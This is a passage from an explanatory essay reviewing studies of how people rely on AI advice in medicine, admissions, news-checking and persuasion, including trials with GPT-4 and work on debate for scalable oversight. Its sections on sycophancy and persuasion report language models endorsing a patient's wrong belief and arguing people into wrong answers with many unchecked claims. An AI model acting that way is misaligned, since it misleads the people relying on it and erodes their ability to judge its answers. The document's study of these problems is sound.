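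This makes agreement much less informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor answers 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model answers 85 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When the two agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time. If the model instead repeats the doctor's answer in half of all cases, that figure falls to 83 per cent. A doctor who still takes agreement as strong confirmation is showing correlation neglect again, because she is counting her own opinion twice.

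The program could avoid this by running the model on the case alone, storing the result, and then adding the doctor's answers. That would keep both first judgements independent, whichever one the doctor sees first. The trial didn't test this version. It compared an arrangement where the doctor might anchor on the model's answer with one where the model might anchor on the doctor's.

Other studies don't settle whether people should write down their own assessment before seeing the system's. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in health care. Clinicians who considered the system's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in arrangements where the clinician or the system handed the case on to the other. But clinicians can consider the two assessments together whether or not they wrote their own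 down first.

### Evidence without a recommendation

If people defer to recommendations, a designer could leave them out, as the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient may have pneumonia, heart failure or a clot in the lung. She picks one of these, and the system lists the findings that support it and those that count against it. She can do the same for the others. The system never shows which diagnosis is most likely, so she has no answer to accept without thinking.

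A list of this kind can mislead someone who counts the items without weighing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a diagnosis starts at even odds. Three findings support it, each 1.5 times as common in people with the disease, and one counts against it, being 20 times as common in people without the disease. The count is three to one in favour, but the odds are 1.5³ ÷ 20, or about 0.17 to 1, so the chance of the disease is about 14 per cent. The system could show the strength of each finding, but then the doctor could combine the numbers, and the design would be close to giving a recommendation.

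Leaving out the program's answer also withholds information from its users. If the program is right more often than they are, they may do worse when they have to reach their own conclusion from its evidence. Ma and colleagues list explanations without recommendations among the methods that have encouraged critical thinking, but warn that such methods can lead people to rely too little on the system.

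There is little direct evidence for the full proposal. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but those people also saw the model's answer, and the groups were small. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the program produced a table of evidence for and against each diagnosis that the doctor or the model had suggested. The doctors also saw the model's own ranking, so the trial can't show what effect the evidence alone would have had.

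### Showing how sure the system is

A system can also give a confidence figure with each answer. The figure is meant to help people accept right answers and question wrong ones, which works only if confidence is higher when the answer is right. Good calibration does not guarantee this. A system that is right 66 per cent of the time and always reports 66 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its figure does not help people tell which answers to reject.

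Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use "metacognitive sensitivity" to mean how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They measure it with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 if confidence is useless for telling them apart and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

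Being able to tell when a system is wrong could matter as much as the system's accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 66 of 100 questions and a person alone would get 55 per cent right. If she could always tell when the system was wrong, she would accept its 66 right answers and answer the other 34 herself. At the same 55 per cent rate, she would get about 19 of those right, for a total of 85.

When the confidence is less than perfect, some right answers look doubtful and some wrong ones look certain. Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the best a person can then do. Let *h* be the person's accuracy and *m* the system's. Let *d* be the gap between the system's average confidence when right and when wrong, measured in log-odds and divided by the standard deviation. It is related to the AUC by AUC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2). The accuracy of the final answers is

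*h* × [*m* × Φ(*r*) + (1 − *m*) × Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *m* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

where

*r* = (logit *h* − logit *m*) ÷ *d* − *d* ÷ 2

and logit *x* is the logarithm of *x* ÷ (1 − *x*). The person accepts the system's answer whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. Φ(*r*) is the share of the system's right answers that fall below that point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong ones. She answers all of those herself, with accuracy *h*, and the last term counts the right answers she accepts.

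The researchers tested the idea on 110 people recruited online. Each person watched 100 three-second animations of moving dots in four colours and judged which colour was most common. After each one, they answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five AIs. Four were right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how informative their confidence was, and the fifth was right 55 per cent of the time.

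The last column below shows the formula's result, assuming the person has a 55 per cent chance of being right on each question. Where the AUC is 0.5, the best policy is to follow the AI. All figures except the AUC are percentages.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.50 | 57 | 67 | 66 |
| 66 | 0.76 | 55 | 69 | 71 |
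| 66 | 0.89 | 53 | 73 | 76 |
| 66 | 0.99 | 53 | 78 | 82 |
| 55 | 0.99 | 57 | 78 | 77 |

Making the confidence more informative raised people's accuracy from 67 to 78 per cent, although the AI's answers were no better. People with the best version beat the AI alone by 12 points and their own unaided score by 25, which is clear synergy. The AI that was right only 55 per cent of the time was as useful as the best of the others, and more useful than the three whose confidence was less informative. People also came fairly close to the formula. (They could exceed it because they knew some answers better than others, which this version of the formula ignores.)

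The conditions were favourable because participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence, which doctors often can't do. An AUC of 0.99 is also exceptionally high. In practice, buyers will seldom have to choose between accuracy and informative confidence. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones usually had more informative confidence too (a correlation of 0.84).

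Radiologists have benefited less. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average. They gave its output too little weight. Help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain output made their readings worse.

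Rajpurkar therefore suggested letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the others to the radiologist, and showing her its output only when she is unsure. This divides the cases as described earlier, so no radiologist would see the AI's confident mistakes. A hospital would need to know the AUC for its own patients before trying this.

### Settling a disagreement factor by factor

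A person may agree with some of a system's reasons and reject others, but one-shot advice gives her no way to respond to them separately. Ma and colleagues designed a procedure called Human-AI Deliberation to allow this. Their test case was graduate admission in the United States. Each applicant had a profile with attributes such as grades, test scores, the rank of their college and the strength of their recommendation letters. The exchange ran as follows:

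1. The person moved a slider for each attribute to show how many percentage points it added to, or took from, the applicant's chance of admission. The program totalled these into an overall prediction.
2. The screen then showed the system's figures for the same attributes, which came from a statistical model trained on other applicants' profiles.
3. A chatbot running on GPT-3.5 picked the attribute with the widest disagreement and asked the person to justify their figure.
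4. The person gave a reason or challenged the system's figure, and the chatbot replied, using patterns in the data where these were relevant. It might report how the applicant's grades compared with everyone else's.
5. The person could change the figure, keep it or continue the discussion. The system's figure could change too.
6. They went on to other attributes for as long as the person wished, and the person then submitted a final prediction.

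The system revised its figure for an attribute by a fixed formula:

new figure = [(1 − *U*) × system's figure + *S* × person's figure] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *U* is the system's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. The language model scored the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic. Suppose the system's figure for an applicant's grades is −10 points and the person's is +6. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.4, the new figure is (0.8 × −10 + 0.4 × 6) ÷ 1.2, or about −4.7.

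This makes the system responsive, but the rule is crude. When *U* is 0, even a perfect argument moves the system only halfway towards the person, and when *U* is 1, any argument that scores above zero moves it all the way. An articulate person who is wrong can also score highly, because the score depends on how well people argue. The new figure always lies between the two old ones, but if the person and the system have independent evidence pointing the same way, the right figure may lie beyond both, as it did for the doctor and the blood test.

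#### The trial

Ma and colleagues recruited people who had been admitted to an American graduate programme and analysed results from 153 of them. 48 deliberated with the system, 51 received its recommendations with explanations, and 54 worked alone. Each person judged four applicants. The researchers chose borderline cases on which people and the system tended to disagree. The figures below are percentages.

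| | Explained recommendation | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Final answers that agreed with the system | 68 | 57 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 65 | 47 |
| Right recommendations not followed | 29 | 32 |

Deliberation reduced over-reliance without clearly increasing under-reliance, since the difference in the last row could be due to chance. This was a better result than the forced pauses of 2021 produced. The researchers conclude that the discussion itself helped, beyond making people think harder.

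However, they report no significant improvement over people working alone. The explained recommendations seem to have made people's decisions slightly worse, and deliberation may only have undone that harm. The system was between 50 and 60 per cent accurate on these cases. The rates in the table fit 50 per cent, or two applicants right out of four. People who deliberated were more accurate than the system, but the cases were picked partly because they were hard for the system.

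Advice that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is worth nothing, so any procedure that made people follow it less would have done no damage. The system was much better on ordinary applicants, getting 80 per cent of a test set right. If people followed right and wrong recommendations at the rates in the table, a system with 80 per cent accuracy would leave them with

- 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 53 = 65 per cent right after deliberation
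- 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 35 = 64 per cent right after an explained recommendation

The seven-point advantage would shrink to about one, and both groups would do far worse than someone who accepted every recommendation. Above an accuracy of about 86 per cent, the explained recommendation would give better results. These figures show how much the result depends on the choice of cases. They are not predictions, because people would probably disagree less often with a better system.

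The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the sliders. Only the deliberation group had to judge every attribute before seeing the system's figures, and that alone may have made them more careful. Another group with sliders and no chatbot would have settled this.

The conversations do contain signs of real exchange. People expressed doubts about the system's view in 32 per cent of them, accepted its arguments in 17 per cent and corrected themselves in 15 per cent. One person complained that the system relied too heavily on grades and undervalued recommendation letters, and others noticed that it favoured American applicants over Asian ones. People shown only a recommendation would not have seen how the system weighted these factors, although the explained version also displayed the weights.

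Of the 48 people who deliberated, 43 felt it had helped them make a better-informed decision. They trusted the system less than the group with explanations did (4.5 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), which was reasonable given the system's record on these cases. They were also less satisfied than people who had worked alone, and one found it "annoying" to have to look for evidence that they were right. The group with explanations was more comfortable than the group that deliberated. It also reported more confidence in its answers than people working alone did, though its answers were no better than theirs.

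### Trials with doctors

Medical trials offer a harder test, because the participants know the subject and the models are often very good at it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Two graders, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

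The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. After adjustment, the difference was two points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial found no clear benefit but did not rule out a modest one. When the researchers ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times, its median score was 92 per cent, which means that doctors with access to it got almost none of its advantage.

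The researchers suggested explanations for this result, such as poor prompting and doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but Sánchez notes that these were never tested. The comparison with GPT-4 alone somewhat favoured the model, because the researchers had spent time refining the instructions they gave it, while the doctors had to work out their own.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a later randomised trial in which access to the same model, GPT-4, seems to have modestly improved doctors' performance on a different task, making decisions about patient care.

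#### Comparing two assessments

Everett and colleagues designed their trial in response to the 2024 result, and used the same cases and scoring scheme. Doctors without the model scored 75 per cent, while the two groups that had it scored 85 and 82 per cent. The model alone scored 87 per cent on average. Doctors therefore did a good deal better with the model than without it (augmentation), but did not outperform the model alone (no synergy).

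The comparison with doctors working alone is weaker than it looks because the trial had no separate group without the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the 75 per cent comes from the first answers of doctors who responded before seeing the model's analysis. The rise from 75 to 82 per cent therefore compares two attempts at the same case by the same doctors, and some of it may come from having a second look. The 85 per cent comes from different doctors, assigned at random, so comparing it with the 75 per cent is more reliable.

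The researchers credit the improvement over the 2024 trial to tailoring the model for collaboration. That is possible, but no group in their trial used the ordinary chatbot for comparison. Their doctors also had more experience with such models, as only 8 per cent were new to generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial. The confidence intervals also overlap, and a true benefit of five to eight points would fit the results of both trials.

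It is also unclear how much the conversation contributed. After the model gave its analysis, the program invited the doctors to discuss the case with it. Of the 43 doctors in the group that had answered first, 14 never did, yet all 14 changed an answer after reading the analysis. In a tenth of that group's cases, the program failed to show the table comparing the two assessments. Much of the benefit may have come from reading a good second opinion, which is one-shot advice rather than dialogue.

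After doctors in the group that answered first saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Most of the falls were by a single point out of four. The model also reduced the number of very low scores, which may matter more to patients than the average does. Unlike the people who deliberated about admissions, these doctors enjoyed the process, and at least 95 per cent in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably already had a favourable view of it.

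Other studies have also found a lack of synergy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled medical studies of language models. In those that tested doctors alone, the model alone and the two together, the combination did not consistently beat the model. These findings all concern performance on set tasks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured such short-term results and seldom measured what happened to patients.

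#### Advice during a consultation

Written cases leave out fact-finding, which is a large part of a doctor's work. In the 2026 trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, 13 family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. In the other 120, the doctors had neither the assistant nor any reference sources.

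Doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the list included the right diagnosis in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. The first choice was right in 57.0 per cent with the assistant and 47.8 per cent without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer. Doctors can normally look things up, so the trial probably overstates what the assistant would add in everyday practice. The researchers' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

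The researchers also checked for over-reliance. In the consultations where doctors had no help, the assistant still ran in the background with its suggestions hidden, which shows how often doctors would make the same mistakes as the assistant on their own. The table gives the share of consultations in which the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion, calculated from the trial's raw counts.

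| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors agreed with the assistant's mistakes 57 per cent of the time when they could see them (29 shared errors) and 40 per cent of the time when they couldn't. Only about 17 percentage points of the agreement can therefore be attributed to the display. After adjustment the increase was still 17 points, but its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8, and the researchers rightly call it only a possible sign of over-reliance.

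In the top row, displaying a right suggestion raised agreement by about 18 points, almost exactly as much as displaying a wrong one. These figures suggest that the doctors gained because the assistant was right in 64 per cent of the consultations where they could see its suggestions, but give little indication that the doctors could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

If every right first diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion whenever that suggestion was right, then doctors were right in 14 of the 47 cases where the suggestion was wrong and hidden, but only 6 of the 51 where it was wrong and visible. The researchers did not report this comparison. It is an estimate from their counts, and the numbers are small, but it points to the same conclusion.

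The trial also scored the assistant's own diagnoses against the doctors' and found no significant difference, whether or not the doctors had help. But 260 consultations were enough to detect only a large difference, so the question of synergy remains open.

The doctors could not reply to the assistant, so it gave one-way advice that changed as the consultation went on. This advice was not a fully independent opinion, because the assistant had only the information that the doctor's questions had drawn out of the patient. If the doctor never asked about a recent flight, both she and the assistant would miss it. The assistant also suggested questions, which may have been its most useful contribution, but the trial did not test them separately from the diagnoses.

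Help appeared to matter most in the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points, while in the easiest quarter it lowered accuracy by about 8. The way the researchers defined difficulty may have exaggerated the benefit in hard cases. They counted a case as hard if doctors without help had got it wrong, and there were only about three unaided consultations per case. A case that three doctors missed through bad luck would count as hard, and the next doctor would probably do better on it with or without the assistant. This weakens the support these results give to showing suggestions only when a doctor is struggling.

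## How conversation can make deference worse

In the admissions trial, people who discussed the applicants with the system followed fewer of its wrong recommendations than people who only read its recommendations. In other experiments, conversation made people more willing to accept a wrong answer, or didn't make them better at finding the right one by themselves.

### Persuasion

Suppose a woman asks a system what happens to the level of a small pond when someone in a boat drops a heavy stone over the side. She thinks the level falls, and she is right, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while it is in the boat but only its own volume, which is less, once it sinks. The system replies that the level must rise, because the stone now takes up room in the water. She objects that the boat floats higher without the stone. The system replies, "Good point, but that makes up for only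 part of the stone's volume." She can't think of an answer, so she changes her mind.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In one of the four experiments, some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer instead of talking with the model. Conversation persuaded people substantially more often than the hint did.

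When nobody told participants the right answers, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the model that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. As with the ChatGPT explanations described earlier, finding an argument convincing was no sign that it was right. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive than arguments for a wrong one only when participants had been very confident of their first answer.

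Language models can be extremely persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated out of 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell people which kind of partner they had. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

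| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

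The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

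People were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the most persuasive models lost a disproportionate amount of accuracy, although false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. A model that makes more claims can therefore become more persuasive while becoming less reliable.

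The AI also influenced donations in a further experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. The AI's effect on political attitudes mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. But by the time such an effect fades, a person may already have acted on it, for example by agreeing to an operation.

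These models had instructions to persuade, and an ordinary assistant would probably try less hard to change people's minds. Political proposals also have no agreed right answer, so Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how much people's views changed but not whether those views became more accurate.

Three countermeasures have reduced persuasion: the limit on length and speed, a warning, and feedback. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is meant to persuade them. But the limit and the warning were tested on attitudes, and anything that weakens every argument will also weaken the correct ones. Feedback helped people distinguish reliable advice from unreliable advice. When Jones and colleagues showed them the right answer after each conversation, participants went along with the reliable model 67 per cent of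 the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent of the time. However, people often ask a system for advice because no one can show them the right answer.

### Sycophancy

A man tells a system that his calf hurts, that he went running on Saturday and that he took a long flight last week. The system replies that it could be a strained muscle or a blood clot, and advises him to see a doctor. "I'm sure it's just a strain," he writes. "I did run on Saturday." The system answers that he is probably right and that a strain would fit well with the run. He then tells his wife he has checked and the computer also thinks it's a strain.

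His second message added only his opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user's stated view regardless of the evidence. One likely cause is that developers commonly train models to produce replies that people rate highly, and people may give higher ratings to replies that agree with them.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured how much a patient's belief can influence a diagnosis. A language model played the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases from the American medical licensing examination. A second model questioned it over three rounds and then chose one of four answers. In one version, the patient gave a neutral account. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers from the start, emphasized the evidence for it, and played down the rest but did not omit it.

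The first two columns below show the percentage of times each model chose the right answer. In the last two, o1-mini, a separate model designed for step-by-step reasoning, read the conversation and chose the answer instead.

| Model that talked to the patient | Neutral patient | Patient with wrong belief | Neutral, o1-mini decides | Wrong belief, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
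| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

The patient's mistaken belief lowered the models' accuracy by between 7 and 39 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. When that model was wrong, it chose the patient's answer 81 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the least affected by this measure, did so 46.7 per cent of the time. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the one third expected if the models' errors were spread randomly among the three wrong options. That baseline is probably too low, because they chose the most plausible wrong option as the patient's belief, and a model might have picked it anyway.

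The patient gave a slanted account as well as an opinion, and the slant might also mislead a careful doctor, so not all of the damage was sycophancy. The simulation involved no human patients, and it was deliberately severe, since few real patients push one diagnosis so steadily. The six models date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to sway. But the problem also appeared in the trial described earlier. When doctors submitted their own diagnoses with the case, the model's list became far more likely to include all of them.

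A user who doesn't know about this will mistake a repetition of their own belief for confirmation of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75 per cent of these cases wrong, and 81 per cent of those errors matched the patient's belief, so it endorsed the wrong belief about 61 per cent of the time, compared with about 16 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of patients' own diagnoses are right and that both models endorse 90 per cent of the right ones. Agreement should then raise a patient's confidence from 50 per cent to about 85 per cent if it comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only to about 60 per cent if it comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two replies could be identical, so the patient can't tell which increase is justified. A patient who treats the reply as an independent opinion ignores the influence of their own belief on it, an error called correlation neglect.

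Zuo and colleagues tried several countermeasures. Telling the models to watch for biased patients changed accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects improved every model's accuracy by at most 5.5 points. Making their output less random didn't help.

Handing the final decision to o1-mini worked better, raising accuracy with the biased patient for every model except GPT-4o. Some of that improvement reflects o1-mini's greater skill at diagnosis, since it also did better with neutral patients. The last two columns of the table separate the two effects. When o1-mini decided, the patient's false belief still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points. That is much less than the 39 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but for GPT-4o the loss grew from 8.5 points to 12.4. When o1-mini both questioned the patient and made the decision, accuracy fell by only about two points,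 from 87.2 to 85.1 per cent. A second model can't fully correct a conversation in which the first has already gone along with the patient.

### Confirmation bias

A tenant who owes a month's rent asks a system, "Why can't my landlord keep my deposit?" The reply gives four reasons why landlords usually have to return deposits, and adds that they may deduct unpaid rent. She asks for more detail about the second reason and ends the conversation more confident than before that she will get all her money back.

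Even if everything a system tells a person is true, she may ask for only one side of the question and overlook the sentence that applies to her. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It can reinforce automation bias, because someone who expects the computer to be right may look for reasons why it is.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this bias as a problem for "scalable oversight", methods that let people check AI systems more capable than themselves. In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 for several minutes and answered again. Participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always. It had answered exactly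 three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent after it. They would have reached 75 per cent by accepting the model's direct answer every time. Of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, they answered 72 correctly. In 40 of those 72 conversations, they drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced the right answer together from several replies, so questioning a system can expose its errors. In another 20, they were lucky that the model argued for the right answer this time.

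The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For every question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the matter online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the freelancers also had a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73 per cent right and those without it got 74 per cent, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer without checking. The research took about 1,700 hours in total if everyone used the full 20 minutes per question.

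After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This is consistent with confirmation bias but doesn't prove it, because people have good reason to favour a system that is usually right, and an amateur can misunderstand a page about contract law without being biased towards either answer.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the pattern also suggests that some people succeeded by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which takes no skill at judging its arguments.

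#### Two advisers on opposite sides

A person with one adviser hears one case and can get used to agreeing with it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the person judges between them. The tenant would also hear from an adviser assigned only to argue that the landlord could keep some of her money.

The measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. In many experiments, researchers make the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it will be right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues describe 2024 work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result. Under those conditions, adding an opposing adviser can improve accuracy a lot. It is harder for debate to outperform an adviser that argues for whichever answer it favours. Kenton and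 colleagues made that comparison in 2024, with weak language models as the judges, and found no consistent overall advantage for debate. The judges did better with debate when the adviser was wrong and worse when it was right.

The first study by Recchia and colleagues tested something similar with human judges. Half of the participants read arguments GPT-3.5 had written for both answers before they questioned it, and these participants moved less towards its answer. On average, a person who began at 50 per cent would have ended up about 74 per cent sure that the model was right after reading both arguments, and about 83 per cent sure without them. Final accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. In an unplanned comparison, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. But people's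 final probabilities were less accurate overall, because they had become warier of a model that was usually right.

A judge who knows which side the model favours may still lean that way. Recchia and colleagues say that a judge should ideally start with no opinion and not know which answer the model prefers. Participants in their study gave an answer first and could ask the model for its view, so the study tested opposition under difficult conditions.

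People could instead try to make the opposing case themselves, but a system may do this better. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had Americans argue with a chatbot about issues such as postal voting. Some defended their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others had to argue against their own view. Those who defended their own view moved about a fifth of a standard deviation further towards the other side. This shows that people took in the opposing case, but not that it made them more accurate.

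Opposing arguments are therefore the most promising countermeasure here, but only for some systems. Suppose they raise a judge's accuracy by *g* points when the adviser is wrong and lower it by *l* points when the adviser is right. If the adviser is wrong a fraction *p* of the time, opposition improves accuracy when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*

If *g* is 20 and *l* is 5, debate improves overall accuracy only when the adviser is wrong more than a fifth of the time. A hospital whose program is wrong in one case in 50 would lose accuracy by holding a debate over every patient, but it might gain accuracy by debating only the kinds of case that the program often gets wrong.

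### Loss of practice

A woman shows a system a photograph of a flooded street and asks whether it is real. The system replies that it is fake, because the reflections don't match the buildings and no news outlet has reported a flood there. The system is right, and it is right again about another picture the following week. By the tenth picture, she has stopped looking at the reflections herself.

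Bainbridge expected operators' skills to decay in this way. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for the same decay in people who used a chatbot to spot false news. They followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed each item with the chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. They then judged four new items without help.

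With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items they judged alone at the end of each session was 15.3 percentage points lower in week four than in the first session.

The fall is between two scores that were both measured right after people had used the chatbot. MIT's own news report, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons, 2026), wrongly describes it as a comparison with people's performance before the study started. People's scores at the start of each session, before any help, are a better measure of lasting skill. These fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, a change small enough to be due to chance.

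The study is therefore much better evidence that people failed to learn than that they lost a skill. It had no group that judged the news without a chatbot, so some of the 15.3-point fall may reflect tiredness or boredom by the third session. Rani and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause. The fall came almost entirely from fake items. Accuracy on these dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. That would make sense if people had come to rely on the chatbot to flag fakes, which is how omission errors happen.

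About a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes. The researchers sorted everyone into five groups by how their comments changed, and classed about a fifth as developing dependence. These groups are not very reliable, since the paper quotes one participant's remarks from the last week as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence. The chatbot was also unusually accurate, because the researchers had already removed the six items it got wrong.

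A system could ask questions instead of giving the answer. Shown the flooded street, it might ask, "What should the reflection of that lamp-post look like?" To look for signs that this helps, Rani and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in each conversation. More guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy on fake items while the chatbot was helping (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance). They were associated with higher accuracy when people then judged new items alone (0.29), and at the start of sessions (0.46). Questions may slow people down at first but teach them what to look for.

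The evidence for this is thin. The researchers examined 21 tactics at several points, so some correlations would look significant by chance, and the correlation of 0.29 only just reached statistical significance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. Not every kind of question was linked to better results, and people tended to do worse alone afterwards when the chatbot had asked how confident they were (−0.42).

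The study did not test any way to counter the loss of practice. To find out whether being asked questions preserves skill, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions, one that gives answers, or no chatbot, and then test everyone without help some weeks later.

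## Using dialogue to write policies

Most of the experiments so far asked people about one case at a time, such as a patient or a news photograph. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what to do in a class of cases. A clinic's rule on late arrivals and a government's formula for calculating benefits are both policies.

Mistakes in a policy repeat. A doctor who misreads a scan harms one patient, but Robodebt's averaging rule produced unlawful debts for about 433,000 people. Repetition also makes checking a better bargain. If a clause will apply to *N* cases, the earlier rule for when a check is worth making becomes

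*N* × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

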